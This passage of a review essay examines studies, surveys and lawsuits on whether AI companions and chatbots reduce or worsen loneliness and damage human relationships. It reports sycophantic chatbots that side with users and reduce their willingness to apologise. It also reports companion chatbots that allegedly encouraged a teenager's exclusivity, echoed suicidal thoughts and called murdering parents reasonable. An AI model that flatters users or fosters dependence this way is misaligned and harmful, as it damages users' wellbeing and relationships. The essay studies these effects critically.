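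Novelty makes short experiments less reliable too. In the week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell most sharply on the first day, and in the UK trial the warm model's advantage was greatest in the first conversation. A four-week trial may also miss effects that take a year to develop. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study that linked loneliness and chatbot companionship in both directions, but the study didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot.

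### People who choose a companion

In most of these trials, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot they hadn't chosen. The results show the chatbot's average effect on those people, but not how a companion affects someone who seeks one out because they are lonely.

People who seek out AI companions seem to differ from the general public. De Freitas and colleagues analysed app reviews and found that 19.5% of those for Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of those for ChatGPT. Most of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness were positive, but disappointed users may delete the app without reviewing it.

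Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, found a similar difference among children. They showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations in which a chatbot comforts a student whose classmates ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot says it cares and promises "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it says that AI has no feelings and gives similar advice in a kind but more neutral tone.

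Among the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the more transparent one. For parents, the figures were 53% and 29%. The children felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot and trusted it more, but didn't find it significantly more helpful.

Children who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one, by about half a standard deviation. They were also more stressed and anxious, though not significantly more depressed. These are correlations, and only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot. The children read conversations rather than talking to a chatbot themselves, so the study can't show whether those with difficulties at home would become more attached to a chatbot or be harmed by it.

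The transparent chatbot was also rather stiff. It called itself "AI", never "I", and cited research on teamwork to an upset child. Some children may have disliked this style, not the reminder that they were talking to a machine. A warm chatbot that was honest about having no feelings might have been more popular, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one.

The loneliest people gained the most from AI companions, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research by De Freitas and colleagues. They also had the most room to improve, and the relief was temporary.

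Trials of the general public can easily miss a large harm or benefit to a minority. In the UK trial, 8% of participants already used AI for company or emotional support every week. Suppose the warm versions had worsened those people's emotional health by half a standard deviation, a substantial harm, and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would have been 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the trial's margin of error.

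A better trial would recruit people who have just signed up for a companion app. Researchers could randomly give some a warmer version and others a cooler one, or make some wait a month for access, and then measure loneliness when nobody has just been chatting. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT on its users to see which they prefer, so a company with a companion app could run such a trial with little extra work.

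## Trials of effects on human relationships

Several trials have looked more directly at whether having a chatbot to talk to changes how people treat their friends and relatives, which loneliness scores don't show. Participants reported how much time they spent with others, how satisfied they were with that time, whom they would turn to for advice, and whether they would apologise after a quarrel. Only one of these trials tested a product sold as a companion.

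### Replika and word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The researchers checked daily screenshots, and the 155 people who finished did their task nearly every day.

Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, to social health (measured with questions about friendships, family and belonging), or to how people thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The groups differed only in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". Replika users scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a stronger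 desire to connect with other people. But the questions don't mention other people, so the users may just have felt a greater need for company.

With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, much larger than most effects in this field. The researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which ruled out much of what people use a companion for. Because ten minutes of Wordle takes as much time away from other people as ten minutes of Replika, the trial could show whether Replika affects relationships differently from a word game, but not whether either one displaces human contact.

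People who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. Their social health scores were no better than other people's, so they may have believed that Replika was helping when it wasn't. People who attributed human qualities to the word games showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing, but only 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. Trying a companion evidently doesn't lead most people to keep using it, though those who download one because they want it may be different.

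### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

A sycophantic chatbot could damage a relationship in one conversation by telling a user who has behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. In each dilemma, other users had decided that the poster was at fault. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

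People who received approval were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined dilemmas and 10% lower, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, in the real conflicts. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

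The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people less willing to apologise and how much came from criticism making them more willing. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because people often read "neutral" replies as approval. An apology also isn't always the right outcome. Reddit users had judged the person at fault in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint of the same research, reports that the team deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor disputes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

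People's willingness to make amends depended on whether the reply approved of their actions. A warm, human-like style made no difference, and neither did telling them that a person had written the reply. A plain assistant that always agrees could therefore damage a friendship as much as an affectionate companion could. The approving replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect.

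Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies as better and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. The chatbot's maker would see that the user was satisfied, but not that a friend never got an apology.

### Three weeks of agreement

Real users ask for advice repeatedly, and in between they talk to people who may disagree with the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of this with 3,075 people.

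The shorter studies tested why a sycophantic chatbot might compete with friends. People said they valued understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Yet when they discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, they rated it higher than a neutral version on understanding and reassurance, but not on practical advice. Afterwards, users of the sycophantic version expected that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

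The longest study divided 1,364 Americans into four groups. People in three groups each had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, depending on their group, and the fourth group had none. People with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for people over the AI was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than the neutral group's. This difference appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't seem to have grown much with use.

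They also rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

Ibrahim and colleagues think this happened because the chatbot gave people a new standard of comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by those in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the difference was 0.13 points.

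The narrower gap between how well people felt understood by their friends and by the AI statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the AI did not account for the fall on its own. The researchers take this as evidence that comparing the AI with friends matters. But the gap also depends on how well people feel their friends understand them. Someone who has had a bad week with friends will probably rate both their friends' understanding and their own social life lower, which would link the gap to satisfaction even if the chatbot had not changed anyone's standards.

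Another possible explanation is that people followed the sycophantic chatbot's advice, which was more self-centred than that of the other versions, and had worse evenings as a result. The researchers had chosen situations in which users were considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. In a related test with another 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

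That result seems to conflict with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which approval made people more certain that they were right. But Cheng's team compared approval with disapproval, while Ibrahim's compared it with neutrality, so criticism may have produced much of the difference that Cheng's team found, although the two teams also asked different questions.

The study also can't show whether sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their social lives than they would otherwise have been, or neutral AI made them more satisfied. The researchers measured satisfaction in the weekly surveys, but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys.

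In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was more useful. Participants had exchanged only a few messages with each version, though, and in the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, much of the early appeal of a warm model wore off within a month.

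### Choosing whom to confide in

Talking to a chatbot may also change whom people go to with their problems. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a chatbot or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their answer. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

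Shi and colleagues conclude that each experience with AI makes people more likely to choose it again, gradually drawing them away from human support. But the result is at least as much evidence that talking to a person can draw people back to human contact. About two-thirds of people had preferred the chatbot to begin with. The 70.1% figure is only slightly above that, while 45.5% is far below it, so most of the difference came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. They had found the stranger less judgmental than they expected.

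The four-week ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT provides better evidence of a shift towards AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people assigned to have personal conversations every day, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% over the month, and the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the preference for a human fell by 5.4% and the preference for an AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those given impersonal subjects. ChatGPT had no instructions to act as a companion or provide emotional support.

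The type of conversation changed people's survey answers about whom they would prefer to talk to, but Fang and colleagues detected no effect on how much they socialised.

### Two weeks without AI

All of these trials gave people a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it, which is a better test of the effects of established habits. To enforce the 14-day or one-day break, they blocked 36 AI services in their 625 participants' browsers and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

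The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations), met others in person more often (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10). In daily surveys they reported interacting with more people, and the difference grew over the two weeks. The average difference in time spent socialising could be due to chance, although it also grew daily. Mood and general well-being did not detectably change, and people did not work longer or shorter hours.

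Productivity, rather than company, was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of these people. This suggests that AI can displace human contact without offering companionship. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling their mother also misses the rest of the conversation. When Zhao and colleagues asked how people's social lives had changed, 7.7% of responses from the two-week group mentioned asking people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 42.3% reported little or no change.

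Differences between users also suggest that AI made people lonely more by replacing requests for help from others than by taking up their time. Stopping benefited people more if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking others. Those who used AI for the most hours a day did not benefit most, although that would be expected if AI made people lonely simply by taking up their time.

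But the experiment doesn't rule out that companionship played a part. About four-fifths of participants had used AI socially at some point, and a large effect on a few of them could have produced a small average effect. The main analysis compared people by how much and how long they had used ChatGPT, not by what they used it for.

### Expectations, drop-out and who took part

Participants in Zhao's experiment knew how long they were giving up AI for. A person who has agreed to two weeks without it may expect to see more of their friends, and may then make more effort to see them or remember more of the times they did. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to make the study's aim harder to guess. That may have helped at the start, but by the second week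 one group was using AI and the other wasn't. But people who expected a break to do them good would probably also have reported better moods, and the participants didn't.

The one-day break was also meant to keep drop-out similar in the two groups, but 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The bonuses probably explain the difference, since participants earned $80 for the longer break and $5.71 for the shorter one. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, their departure would make giving up AI look more beneficial than it was.

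Drop-out matters more for the follow-up two weeks later, when the group that had given up AI for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey, and about a third of the one-day group was missing. Drop-out from that group alone could explain the whole difference only if the missing people were nearly half a standard deviation less lonely than those who stayed. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have exaggerated the effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted their analysis of the two-week period for drop-out, but such adjustments can only correct for differences that the researchers measured.

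The lasting benefit is also odd, because usage records from participants who shared them showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use between the groups by then. People may have kept up the contacts they had made during the break, or they may have still thought of themselves as less lonely because they remembered the break fondly.

The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 1,250 met all the criteria, including being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who consider ChatGPT a close friend or can't do their jobs without it would probably have refused, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the people most attached to it.

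Zhao and colleagues recruited enough participants to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but found one a third of that size. Their result for loneliness is compatible with a true effect from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. A research grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants, but the company had no role in the study, and the result was not favorable to its product.

### Time with people or satisfaction with them

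The trials' results seem to conflict on how AI affects people's social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction but no change in time spent with others. Zhao and colleagues found more contact when people gave up AI, but no clear change in satisfaction. Guingrich and Graziano found no effect on either.

| Trial | What it compared | Contact with people | Satisfaction with social life |
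|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika with word games, three weeks | Amount not measured | No significant difference in social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic with neutral AI, three weeks | No significant difference in time | Lower with sycophantic AI, by 0.20 standard deviations |
| Fang and colleagues | Personal with other conversations with ChatGPT, four weeks | No significant difference | Not among the main measures |
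| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI with one day without it | More in-person contact without AI, by 0.18 | Higher without AI, by 0.14 (may be chance) |

Differences in what the trials compared explain much of their disagreement. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic and neutral chatbots had the same number of conversations. Any time this took away from friends was about the same in both groups, so comparing them couldn't reveal it. The ChatGPT trial and the trial comparing Replika with word games had the same limitation. Only Zhao and colleagues took AI away without giving people another daily task in its place, and only they found a difference in contact. De Freitas similarly criticizes the main studies on whether companions replace people for lacking a group without AI.

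The results on satisfaction are also more similar than they appear. Giving up AI raised satisfaction by 0.14 standard deviations, which just missed statistical significance, while sycophancy lowered it by 0.20. These results could both be true if AI replaces some conversations and makes others feel less rewarding. But in the UK trial, warmer models were also more sycophantic, and they had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection. Enjoying time with friends slightly less may not be enough to make people feel lonely.

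The evidence on companions in particular is more limited. The Replika trial was too small to detect effects of this size, and the other trials used general-purpose models. No trial here took a companion away from people who had chosen one. Zhang and colleagues followed such people for about a year but did not assign anyone to use a companion or stop using one.

### Whether small effects matter

A difference of 0.19 points in satisfaction is too small for most people to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it could still matter because hundreds of millions of people use these systems. But a trivial change doesn't become serious when it happens to many people, because each of them is still barely affected. The argument is stronger if the change pushes some people past a point where their lives get noticeably worse.

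Suppose people's satisfaction with their social lives follows a bell curve, and the least satisfied 10% are unhappy enough to withdraw socially. If everyone's satisfaction fell by 0.20 standard deviations, about 14% would be that unhappy, or 40,000 more people in every million. By the same reasoning, if 10% of people are very lonely and everyone's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, the very lonely share would fall to about 8.4%.

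These figures assume that everyone changes by the same amount and that the effect lasts, and neither is certain. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy affected people with weaker social ties more, which gives the first assumption some support. Three weeks is too short to test the second, because people could later get used to a flattering chatbot, or their friendships could slowly get worse. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI, which could be just as small for each person and just as widespread.

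Trials of individuals may also miss effects on other people. When one of Zhao's participants asked a colleague for ideas instead of ChatGPT, the colleague had a conversation too, but the researchers didn't survey colleagues. The participants' friends could still use AI during the experiment, so they had no more reason than before to call the participants. If a whole office or family stopped asking AI for help, each person would make and receive more requests, and contact could increase by more than a trial of separate individuals would show. Some colleagues might find the extra interruptions a nuisance.

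## Surveys of users, including those that follow them over time

Unlike most of the trials, surveys can reach people who chose to use a companion and have done so for months or years. But those people may have differed from everyone else before they started, a problem researchers call selection.

### Why one survey can't settle the question

Suppose a survey in May finds that a man who talks to a companion every night is lonely. He may have moved in March to a city where he knew nobody, and downloaded the app in April. Or he may have downloaded it in January, when he saw friends every week, and then gradually stopped seeing them. His answers in May would be the same either way. If he was lonely before he downloaded the app, blaming it for his loneliness would get cause and effect backwards, a mistake known as reverse causation.

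Monthly surveys would show whether a person started using a companion app before or after withdrawing from friends. Surveys a year apart might not, because both changes could happen between them. Even knowing the order can't rule out a third cause, such as slowly worsening depression that leads someone first to download the app and then to stop answering friends' messages.

According to the University of Ottawa's website, 39,761 pupils in Ontario answered a survey between May 2025 and March 2026, and one in five had used AI for emotional needs. Those who had were more likely than other pupils to have serious emotional problems, feel isolated and doubt that they mattered to anyone. Even a sample this large doesn't show whether the AI use led to these problems or the problems led to the use, but a teacher can still treat such use as a warning sign.

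Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt found a similar pattern among Danish high-school students. According to the blog Mr Branding (2025), 14.6% of these students had friend-like conversations with chatbots and only 2.4% had social or emotional ones. The smaller group was lonelier and felt less supported by other students. Its members said they turned to chatbots when they were lonely, angry or in a bad mood, which suggests that the feelings often came first. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* quotes Herbener as saying the study can't establish cause.

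### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), studied 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, half of whom had used it for more than a year. The researchers measured well-being by averaging the answers to six questions, which covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

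Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. People who come for entertainment seem to be able to come to see the chatbot as something like a friend, though some of these descriptions may refer to a role in a story.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported well-being 0.48 lower than others who used them equally intensively. The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but their size only makes sense on the original seven-point scale, so the gap is probably about half a point. That is as large as the gap between single people and those with a partner. In a separate model that adjusted for the number of close friends and relatives instead of intensity of use, the companionship gap was 0.22. Some of the difference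 may therefore be due to companionship users having fewer close friends and relatives.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively or were more willing to confide in them. These two patterns are quite different, as the coefficients in the table show. They give the difference in well-being that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

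| | Main purpose is companionship | Main purpose is something else |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| More willing to disclose | −0.30 | +0.08 |

Heavy companionship users reported no lower well-being than light ones. Among everyone else, heavier users reported higher well-being, so the gap between the two groups widened with intensity of use. The intensity scale may explain some of this. It includes questions about whether people are proud of using chatbots and would be sorry to lose them, so it partly measures enthusiasm, and cheerful people may be more enthusiastic about most things.

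More worryingly, companionship users who were more willing to confide reported lower well-being. Confiding in another person is usually associated with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't confide in return and may respond badly to someone in crisis. But people in crisis also have more to confide. In the 237 chat histories that participants donated, 60.8% of the conversations with high disclosure involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Both patterns rest on about 133 people who named companionship as their main purpose, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions.

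People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that having few friends mattered less to the well-being of people who used chatbots this way, as it should if companions made up for missing friends. They also found no sign that companionship use was worse for people with few friends.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university AI institute's account of the research, reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks. The paper's figures imply the opposite. Among people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, more intensive use was associated with well-being 0.36 higher, compared with 0.14 higher among those whose networks were one standard deviation larger.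 The researchers suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends, but the figures are equally consistent with chatbots helping most when friends are scarce.

### The same users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about 12 months later, when 439 responded. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the share who described their relationship with the chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 52% to 66%.

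People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later, and more likely to be using them for companionship. Starting out with companionship as the purpose made no detectable difference to whether people kept using them. People who were more willing to confide at the start did not use chatbots more heavily later, which counts somewhat against the theory that disclosure deepens the bond.

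The researchers then tested social displacement as a chain with two links. In the first, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, by 0.17 standard deviations. In the second, each standard deviation of time with others went with well-being 0.14 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for well-being a year earlier. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

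−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations.

Companionship use and willingness to disclose gave the same result to two decimal places. The effect is tiny. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would drop about one place from the middle of a ranking of 100 people, or score roughly 0.03 points lower on a seven-point scale. At two standard deviations above average, the drop would be twice as large.

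By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, less time with people accounts for less than a third of the link between chatbot engagement and lower well-being, though they conclude that it is the main explanation. After they accounted for time with people, the remaining association between intensity of engagement and well-being was −0.06, more than twice the indirect effect. It wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, it was −0.11 and significant.

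Timing is a bigger problem, because the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once, and the first survey didn't ask about time with people. This means the order of the second and third steps of the chain isn't established. Someone who lost their job a month before the follow-up would have more time for Character.AI, see fewer colleagues and probably feel worse, and this would count as displacement in the model.

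Only chatbot use at the first survey clearly came before later well-being. It had no significant direct association with well-being a year later, once the researchers had accounted for well-being at the start and chatbot use at the end. They also simulated people's chatbot use between the surveys. The association stayed negative, but it was weaker the closer the simulated use was to the first survey. This could mean that only recent use matters, or that people use chatbots more while they are feeling low. The models of later chatbot use didn't include earlier well-being as a predictor, so they can't be used to determine whether unhappy users went on to use chatbots more.

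Drop-out adds further uncertainty, since 63% of the original participants didn't return. Most of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and so couldn't be contacted. That is less worrying than if they had refused, but the people who did return had lower well-being at the start, used chatbots less intensively and were more often single than those who didn't. Because they started with lower well-being, the lower average at the follow-up isn't evidence of a decline.

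The researchers corrected for drop-out using people's first answers and their past activity on Prolific. But if heavy users whose lives had since improved were the most likely to drop out, heavy use would still look worse than it is.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, had better data on timing because they surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered every time.

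With several surveys, researchers can test both directions. A simple version uses two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

If b is positive, people who use chatbots more become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonely people increase their use. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other.

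Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with one question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months. People who felt isolated later used chatbots more for social purposes, and people who increased their use later felt more isolated. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still used chatbots more four months later, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

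So the evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely. The harm could be real but hard to see, because the broader measure barely changes in four months and is therefore poor at detecting small effects. Alternatively, the result from the single question could be a fluke. Folk and Dunn urge caution because they hadn't fixed their analysis in advance. That result does at least agree with the trial in which people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

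The study also weakens the alternative explanation that events such as divorce or a move to a new city make people lonely and lead them to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn asked about such events and found that people who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but didn't use chatbots more. Slower changes, such as worsening depression or a fading friendship, could still cause both loneliness and chatbot use.

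"Social purposes" included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company, and between 26% and 30% of people reported some such use in each survey. The findings therefore apply to ordinary adults who sometimes talk to a chatbot about their lives, but may not apply to someone who has been in a relationship with a Replika for three years.

### People who are close to an AI and not lonely

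Some users may do well even when the average result is poor. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for distinct types of user among 467 adults in the US and the UK who used AI for social purposes. Three-quarters had a general-purpose assistant in mind as their companion.

Sahandi and Banks used latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar combinations of answers. The answers covered how useful people found the AI, how enriching and coordinated the relationship felt, how much the AI seemed part of themselves, and whether they thought it could feel. Five groups fitted the data well, although six did better on one statistical criterion.

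People who scored high on closeness usually scored high on usefulness too, so the groups differed mostly in degree, not in whether they treated the AI as a tool or a companion. Even the group that felt closest to the AI was undecided about whether it could feel, averaging 3.94 on a seven-point scale. This suggests that people can form a strong bond with an AI without sincerely believing that it has feelings, which matters for estimating how many users are deceived and how many are playing along.

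The most bonded group was the least lonely, at 2.63 out of seven, compared with 4.05 for the group that treated the AI most like an object. But the most bonded group was only 6.5% of the sample, or about 30 people, and its loneliness didn't differ significantly from two of the other four groups. Group membership explained 4% of the variation in loneliness.

The grouping explained 34% of the variation in relatedness, the sense of being close to and cared for by others. But the researchers had sorted people partly by how close they felt to an AI, and the relatedness question asked how interacting with the AI affected their feelings of closeness. It is therefore hardly surprising that the closest group said the AI made them feel close.

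These results seem to conflict with the Character.AI survey, but in both, people who were more enthusiastic about their chatbots tended to report better lives. The Character.AI survey found lower well-being among users who came mainly for company, whereas everyone in the sample that Sahandi and Banks analysed used AI socially. Surveys of current users also miss people who tried an AI companion, felt worse and quit, which makes the remaining relationships look healthier.

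*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses how much a user's bond with an AI companion depends on the product and how much on the person. The researchers surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI about their companions, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions.

People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new chatbot highly. In the second week, they felt about 0.8 points less attached to it than to their own companion on a seven-point scale. By the fourth week the gap was about 0.2 points, which may be due to chance. After only four conversations, people reported nearly as much attachment to a bot with no name or backstory, so much of the attachment seems to come from the users themselves. They still rated their own companion 0.8 points higher on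 being special and irreplaceable.

Hwang and colleagues call the new chatbot generic, but its instructions described it as "an AI companion" and told it to listen to people's stories. Only 84 people were left by the fourth week. If those who disliked the bot left, average attachment would have risen even if nobody grew fonder of it. The study measured attachment and dependence, not loneliness, so it shows how a bond may form but not whether the bond does any good.

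### Imagined companions and matched users

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes a paper in the journal Psychology & Marketing by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria. The researchers analysed online comments about Replika and ran two experiments in which students imagined using a chatbot. Despite the headline, they didn't follow companion users over time.

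In the first experiment, 167 students read about a conversation with either an empathetic chatbot or a robotic one, then answered questions about their well-being. Those who read about the empathetic chatbot rated their mental state higher and their social lives lower. Feeling close to the chatbot statistically accounted for both differences. In the second experiment, with 350 students, some watched a video of a chatbot in augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real world, and imagined it sitting beside them. Both differences were larger among these students.

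The students in the experiments only read a scenario, which can't change how many friends they have. Their answers show how they think a caring chatbot would affect them, or perhaps how reading about one changes their answers for a few minutes. The Replika comments come from real users, one of whom wrote, "I am hardly left with any time to talk to my friends". But people who post about an app are unlikely to be typical users, so the comments can't show how common this problem is.

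*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) dealt with selection more directly. It matched social media users who had taken up AI companions with similar users who hadn't, then compared how each group's posts changed. Suppose the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 2% to 3% among companion users and from 2% to 2.4% among the others. Something other than companions would explain the 0.4-point rise common to both groups, and companions might explain the remaining 0.6 points among their users.

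Companion users wrote more about emotions, grief and other people, which could mean they had become more open, but they also expressed more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts.

The method assumes that, without companions, the two groups' posts would have changed in the same way. Researchers can match people on what they posted before, but not on events they never mentioned, such as a bereavement that led someone to download the app. Posts are also an imperfect guide to feelings. Someone who has spent months telling a companion about their loneliness may simply find it easier to write about it in public.

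## Lawsuits and the loss of companions

Surveys average over many people, so they can miss what happens to a few, while case reports describe one person in detail. A chat log records what a companion wrote to someone and when. This is enough to establish that companions sometimes behave that way, but not how often they do or what would have happened to that person without one.

Suppose two million teenagers use an app, and five in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 100 of the app's users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect on anyone. If the app prevented 20 of those deaths, lawyers and journalists could still find 80 cases, and the 20 survivors would be much harder to identify. If the app caused 50 more deaths, it might be impossible to tell from any one case whether the app had caused it.

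A lawsuit is also one side's account, written to win. But courts can make a company hand over internal records, which outside researchers can't.

### The Florida case

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a later suit against the company, summarises her allegations. A month or two after he began using the app, his parents noticed that he was withdrawn and spent more time alone in his room. He developed problems at school and was newly diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder. Garcia alleges that chatbots had sexual conversations with him, encouraged him to be exclusive and echoed his suicidal thoughts. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), she also said the chatbot misleadingly presented itself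 as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist.

In his journal, Setzer wrote that he couldn't go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with, and that when they were apart, both of them "get really depressed and go crazy". This is strong evidence of attachment, because he wrote it before there was any lawsuit. He also seems to have believed that the character suffered without him, as De Freitas's theory of caregiving would predict. The evidence that the app caused him to withdraw from people is weaker. He withdrew after he started using it, but a boy who was becoming depressed might withdraw and turn to a chatbot at about the same time.

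Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's case proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology. The defendants also settled four cases from New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability and that the companies did not disclose the terms. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death or whether the company had designed it to hold his attention.

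In another of the families' cases, a chatbot allegedly told a 17-year-old that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time. A chatbot will tend to keep users if it sides with them against anyone who restricts their use of it. But sycophancy could produce such a reply even if nobody designed the chatbot to resist parents.

### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

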